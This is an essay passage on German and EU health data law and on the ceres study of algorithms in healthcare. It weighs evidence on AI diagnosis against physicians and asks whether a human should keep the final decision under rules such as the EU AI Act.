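Governments soon faced such questions in the pandemic. In April 2020 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which Woopen then chaired, published *European Solidarity and the Protection of Fundamental Rights in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). According to an approving report by COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops of the EU, the group urged governments to monitor whether technology that suspends fundamental rights, even temporarily, is necessary and proportionate. Germany's Corona-Warn-App placed few limits on these rights. According to Krämer (2023),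 people chose whether to install it and whether to report a positive test, and the data stayed on their phones. The group wrote its statement jointly, and a limited search found no statement by Woopen herself on the app or on the health data laws that Germany and the EU have since passed.

At first, German patients had to ask for an electronic patient record and agree to each step of its use. Only a few in every thousand did so, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Opt-out bei der Patientenakte*. The government therefore switched to an opt-out rule, under which health insurers create a record for everyone who does not object. The new record started on 15 January 2025 (Citeline, *Germany's ePatient Record Needs More Industry Input, Say Medtechs*), and the nationwide rollout followed on 29 April (Logan, 2025, *How to opt out of an Electronic Patient File (ePA) in Germany*).

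Germany's **Health Data Use Act** (*Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz*, Bundesministerium der Justiz 2024) took effect on 26 March 2024. It covers research for the common good, and its first section describes health care as a "learning system". The American Institute of Medicine had outlined that idea in 2007, so the phrase is no sign of Woopen's influence. Röhrig, Schlünder and colleagues (2024), in *Das Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz und seine Bedeutung für die Forschung*, call the act the first uniform federal basis for research with data from patient care. The act lets institutions use such data for their own research without patients' consent. Röhrig and colleagues consider this especially relevant to emergency and intensive care, where many patients cannot give consent.

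The **European Health Data Space** is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, though most of its rules on research will apply from 2029. It gives people access to their electronic health data across borders and lets researchers apply to public bodies to use such data. People can opt out of research use without giving a reason, but member states may make exceptions for certain public purposes. The regulation forbids researchers to re-identify anyone, and forbids using the data to disadvantage people in insurance or employment.

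Critics object most of all to the opt-out. The federal data protection commissioner, BfDI, argued that a right to object is not equivalent to consent, which an informed person gives in advance for a particular case. In *Schweigen ist keine Zustimmung* (Silence is not consent), Andreas Meißner writes that the state simply presumes agreement and that the project overwhelms many people. Another concern is discrimination based on what the record contains, a risk that Manuel Hofmann of Deutsche Aidshilfe, an HIV organization, discusses in heise online's *Interview on e-patient files*. For instance, a patient may want a specialist to know about an HIV infection but may not want every practice they visit to know.

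Supporters reply that patients gain more from good data than they lose. Sylvia Thun, a professor of digital medicine, wrote in her slides for a forum of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023) that her data belong to her and to the "medical solidarity community", and that perfect data protection will never exist. According to the Medizinischer Dienst Bund's *Mehr Forschung dank mehr Daten* (2023), Alena Buyx, then the council's chair, said that Germany needs better data protection in practice, not less of it. Kühling (2023), a law professor, used self-determination as an argument against the critics, saying that authorities should not paternalistically forbid people to give their data to research.

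Kühling's argument supports people who actively choose to share, but it has little bearing on those who never respond. In AOK-Bundesverband's *Einstellungen zum Thema elektronische Patientenakte* (2023), a survey of 10,000 adults by a group of health insurers, more than 60% favored the opt-out, but about 30% were undecided or did not know the rule. Someone who has never heard of the rule has not made an informed decision by failing to object. The low numbers under the old system are just as hard to interpret, because many people who never asked for a record may have been put off by the effort or unaware that it existed. Rams, Rudolph and Zyumbileva, in *Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen zur Stärkung der Patientinnen- und Patientenautonomie*, argue that a purely individual idea of autonomy is not enough here, and that digital systems must be reliable, inclusive and easy to navigate.

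Woopen's most relevant remarks date from 2021, before these laws. She favored an informed opt-out for organ donation but thought a general one unsuitable for research data, because research is so varied and the potential for abuse greater. At most, she thought, an opt-out for research data should apply to defined areas, and only after changes to the technical, institutional and legal framework. She also called for a European solution. She was not judging the present rules, which have since changed that framework, and her objection concerned research, not the creation of a patient record for treatment.

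Another German draft law, GeDIG, would let insurers store data they process directly in the patient record. The trade union federation DGB warns that this could lead to hidden profiles of patients, and that extensive opt-out rules could undermine informational self-determination. On the research side, TMF (2026) supports the aim of a planned Research Data Act but finds it unclear which duties university hospitals would have under it, and how these would fit with the Health Data Use Act and the European regulation.

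## May an algorithm decide how a patient is treated?

Laws on health data determine who may analyze a patient's file, but not how much weight a doctor should give the result or whether software may act on it without a doctor. Woopen and three colleagues at ceres took up these questions in *Algorithms in Digital Healthcare*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and concluded that software may recommend a treatment but a human being must decide.

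The study is an exploratory literature review. Between 18 January and 5 April 2018, Friele and colleagues searched two general databases and two specialist ones, one for medicine and one for philosophy, and considered the first 150 hits in each. They also searched the web for products and research projects. They used 77 publications on applications and 40 on ethics. They set no strict inclusion criteria, so the study shows the range of uses and worries in 2018 but not how common any of them was. Several product descriptions rely on manufacturers' accounts.

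Friele and colleagues named seven core principles but did not rank them: informational self-determination, freedom to decide and act, avoiding harm, preventing discrimination, treating people fairly when their interests clash, distributing scarce resources justly, and beneficence (doing good for the patient).

They also thought that nobody can settle who is responsible for a bad outcome by looking at individuals alone, and they divided responsibility into three levels. If software overlooks a tumor, we can ask at the individual level whether the doctor should have noticed. At the institutional level, we can ask whether the hospital should have bought the software and how well it trained its staff. At the societal level, we can ask whether the law should have allowed the product.

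### Recommendations and decisions

The central argument has two premises. The first is that treatment often means choosing between options with different benefits and drawbacks, which requires human judgment. For example, one psoriasis drug may clear the skin faster, but a woman taking it must not become pregnant. Software can estimate how well each drug will work, but not how much a possible pregnancy matters to her. The second premise is that someone must answer for the choice, and only humans can bear moral responsibility. Friele and colleagues therefore accepted that a software recommendation can have the "character of a qualified second opinion", a phrase they took from Rasche, but insisted that a human must always make the decision.

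An automatic insulin pump is a difficult case for this rule. A sensor under the skin monitors the blood of a person with diabetes, and the system releases insulin when necessary, without anyone approving each dose. The authors replied that humans still make the decisions, because the dose depends on the programming and settings that programmers, patients, doctors and nurses have chosen.

This reply saves the rule, but the rule would then forbid nothing. If setting up a system counts as deciding everything it later does, then humans would also be "deciding" when software chose cancer drugs without any doctor looking at the result. A better defense of the pump is that its task is narrow, the patient has agreed to it, and someone can correct the dose or switch the pump off. The unattended cancer software would fail at least the first of these tests.

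The authors insisted on consent. If a system monitors vital signs and automatically sends a message without the patient's consent, it violates the patient's personal rights. If it also gives a drug without consent, it violates the patient's bodily integrity. The authors wanted doctors to explain which algorithms they use and what the risks are, and noted that suitable explanatory materials did not yet exist.

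### Opacity, errors and bias

Some algorithms learn their own rules from data, and even computer scientists cannot always follow how they reach a result. When this black-box problem arises, doctors can hardly give patients a full explanation. If such a system recommends the wrong drug, the doctor may be unable to tell whether the error is isolated or will affect every similar patient.

It is also unclear whether the programmer, the institution that offers the system, the treating physician or perhaps even the patient should answer for the mistake. Friele and colleagues called the question unresolved. One published proposal would make the treating physician liable for every final decision. That would give an injured patient someone to hold to account, but it would also make doctors answer for faults they could not have detected.

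Bias can enter through the training data. The authors recalled a Google photo app that labeled people with dark skin as gorillas because its developers had trained it mainly on pictures of people with light skin. A similar failure in medicine could harm patients. Less obviously, the data can also be uneven because hospitals that already work digitally produce more of it than others.

Even with good data, some cell samples will be uncertain when software sorts them into healthy and diseased. Someone has to choose the threshold for classifying them, which means deciding whether false alarms or missed cases are worse. This is a value judgment, and patients and doctors may never learn that anyone made it.

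Another example in the study is MedAware, a system that warns doctors about unusual prescriptions. It learns what is normal from millions of patient records and treats a large deviation as a probable error. This should catch many errors, but it could also flag an unusual prescription that is right for a particular patient and miss a mistake that most doctors make.

### Six scenarios

The authors then applied their three levels of responsibility to six cases from research and practice.

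| Scenario | What the software does | Detail from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Looks for signs of depression in Instagram photos | 43,950 photos from 166 users |
| Voice | Looks for signs of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder in recorded interviews | Over 75% accuracy for depression among 43 participants |
| Treatment decisions | Predicts which therapy will work best for a patient with psoriasis | Records of 213 patients |
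| Illness and drug effects | Estimates which diseases a patient will develop within a year | Data from 1.2 million patients at a New York hospital |
| Paralysis | Translates brain signals into stimulation of the forearm muscles | Control of six wrist and hand movements |
| Housing for older people | Uses sensors to detect unusual events and alert staff | People with dementia may be unable to give informed consent |

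The third and first scenarios show most clearly what the distinction between recommending and deciding can achieve.

#### Choosing a therapy for psoriasis

Researchers in Dresden built a system that works like the product suggestions in an online store. It used data from 1,111 consultations with 213 patients. One algorithm predicted how a patient would respond to a therapy based on how other patients had responded. A second algorithm also used data such as age and other illnesses. The first did better because the second gave too much weight to less relevant information. But the first has little data to use when a patient has hardly any treatment history, and a combination of the two made the best predictions.

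Friele and colleagues saw clear opportunities for software in medicine. They cited an estimate that a new cardiology paper appears every 2.7 minutes, more than any doctor can read. Software can search this literature, check for drug interactions and, ideally, leave the doctor more time for the patient.

The main risk is that doctors will follow the software even when their own judgment is better. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to give more weight to a computer's output than to what the doctor sees and hears from the patient. Another is liability, since a doctor who rejects a recommendation and harms the patient may find it harder to justify the decision than one who followed the software. The paper therefore expressed doubt that a formal right to the final say would be enough, and quoted other researchers who thought people unlikely to revise an algorithm's preliminary decision.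 It also mentioned a proposal that a doctor's freedom to depart from a recommendation should depend on the risks of the treatment and the system's known error rate.

The Dresden system also uses the word "preference" mainly to mean that a patient responded well to a therapy, not that the patient wanted it. The woman who hopes to become pregnant could therefore receive a "preferred" drug that she would refuse. The developers intended to take patients' values into account, but the ceres authors agreed with critics who say that a doctor has to know these values personally to turn a prediction into advice.

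They left open whether software should help decide whether to end life support, and whether a health system may use it to find the cheapest effective therapy. They distinguished this second use from deciding which patients are "worth" treating, which they thought would threaten human dignity and trust in the health system.

#### Finding depression on Instagram

In 2017 the American researchers Reece and Danforth asked whether an algorithm could recognize depression from Instagram photos. Of their 166 participants, 71 had been diagnosed with depression. These 71 posted more blue, gray and dark pictures, received fewer "likes" and seldom showed several people in one photo. Reece and Danforth compared the algorithm's results with those of general practitioners who diagnosed depression without questionnaires, taken from a review of 118 studies. More than half of the doctors' positive diagnoses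 were wrong, and the algorithm produced notably fewer false alarms.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because about 43% of the participants had depression. Suppose a test detects 70% of people with depression and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people with the same share of depression as in the study, it would flag 301 correctly and 114 wrongly. If only 5% had depression, the same test would flag 35 correctly and 190 wrongly, so most of the people it flagged would not have depression.

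Friele and colleagues still thought such software could reach people who never see a doctor because they are shy, lack knowledge or live where there are no services. But people post pictures for other users, not for a medical examination. Friele's group held that users alone should decide whether anyone analyzes their posts for mental illness. They doubted that a new option in the settings would protect users, since most people accept useful-sounding offers too quickly. Employers, insurers and advertisers might also want the results.

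An automatic message about possible depression would be an unsolicited diagnosis, and people have a right not to know about such risks. The message could also make someone feel worse, especially if no therapist is available. The paper cites Samaritans Radar, a 2014 app meant to identify vulnerable people on social media. Its operators withdrew it after a few days because stalkers and trolls could have used the same information.

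Here the rule that humans must decide offers little protection. Someone can lose a job or come to see themselves differently because of the prediction alone, even though the software prescribes nothing and a doctor may never be involved. Consent and limits on who may receive the result are more useful safeguards.

### What the authors demanded

The final chapter contains a long list of tasks. The most important are these:

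- Training should teach doctors and nurses how algorithms work and how to interpret and explain their results.
- Hospitals need common data standards and complete, careful records.
- Patients should learn which algorithms contribute to their diagnosis or treatment.
- Developers should work with other disciplines and consider ethical problems from the start.
- Public structures should review medical algorithms, certify them if necessary, and monitor learning systems for discrimination.
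- Health systems should use algorithms only with evidence that they are effective and efficient.

The authors also wanted a public debate in which experts do more than inform laypeople. Woopen set out her own questions for it in *Algorithms*, the foundation's summary by Kostera and Thranberend (2019): what people expect from a digital health system, how much society wants to invest in prevention, and what price it will pay for medical advances.

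The authors called for an "ethics of algorithms" whose rules programmers could build into machines, so that the machines could recognize moral norms and resolve dilemmas. This fits badly with the rest of the study, where they denied that decision-support software can make judgments based on ethical values. Perhaps they meant only that software should stay within rules that humans have set. That would be consistent, but it doesn't explain how software could resolve a true dilemma, in which those rules conflict.

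### Are machines worse at evaluating information?

Friele and colleagues wrote that machines are systematically better than humans at storing and managing data but systematically worse at evaluating information. The second claim is empirical and no longer holds, at least for diagnosis. Friele and colleagues themselves expected machines to surpass human experts in diagnostic accuracy soon. Kostera and Thranberend already reported a German study in which AI did better than 136 of 157 dermatologists at diagnosing melanoma.

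Those systems had one narrow task. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" suggest diagnoses, debate them and choose the next question or test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

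Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized an earlier version of the test because its 21 physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The new study partly meets this objection, since its physicians did better with reference materials but remained far behind the AI. According to 박 (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24, TechCrunch also objected that in real hospitals, specialists or teams handle cases this difficult. The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with a Boston hospital to examine that.

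A second *Science* study included real emergency cases. In it, OpenAI's o1, now an old model, consistently outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Epocrates' medical editors still advise doctors to use such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

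The ceres paper also states that decision-support software has no general background knowledge. That was a fair description of specialized programs in 2018, but it does not fit large language models, which learn from text on almost every subject. This leaves the narrower claim that software cannot judge what matters to a particular patient, and tests of diagnostic accuracy do not address that claim.

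### Should a human still have the last word?

The premise about responsibility does not depend on whether doctors or algorithms diagnose better. But if doctors make an algorithm's results worse when they review them, a rule that gives doctors the last word is worse for patients' health.

There is some evidence of this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it made little use of its good advice.

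Doctors can also trust bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all been trained in AI. One group saw correct suggestions from a language model, and the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group's accuracy was 85%, and the second's was 73%. The physicians made the final decisions, but this did not reliably protect patients from the errors.

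Long use of AI may weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28% before the centers introduced it to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

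Those who would give up routine human review can appeal to the ceres study's own principles. The study says that using a system that performs worse than doctors would violate the duty to avoid harm. By the same reasoning, it is wrong to insist on a doctor's review if that review leads to more wrong diagnoses. Responsibility also does not require a person to check every result. A laboratory can answer for its automated blood tests without anyone repeating them by hand.

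On the other hand, a flawed algorithm repeats its mistake with every similar patient, so somebody must be able to notice it. Doctors who rarely diagnose patients themselves may lose that ability. A patient may also have told the doctor something that isn't in the file. And an injured patient needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right, which is hard if a hospital can only cite good average results.

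These are strong reasons for human oversight, but they do not show that a doctor should be free to overrule every diagnosis. A hospital could test the software regularly, have doctors examine samples and unusual cases, and accept liability for the rest. Treatment is different because it depends on what the patient wants. In the ceres papers, the human who must decide is usually the physician, but self-determination gives the decision to the patient, who may refuse whatever a doctor recommends.

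Current German projects still leave treatment decisions to physicians and patients. Universität Regensburg's *AI at the moment of critical decisions* describes transplant research in which software calculates a kidney patient's risk of organ rejection or infection and displays it as a curve, while physicians and patients make the final decisions. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) likewise presents AI as support for doctors in *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). A limited search found no statement by Woopen on medical AI since 2023, apart from her talk that year on prediction in medicine, so it is unclear whether the newer results have changed her view.

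### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies medical software as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Manufacturers must design such systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

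These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 and to some other uses, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, from 2 December 2027.

The act does not require a doctor to approve each result, so an insulin pump that works by itself can comply if somebody can supervise and stop it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to the ceres rule. Since May 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents.
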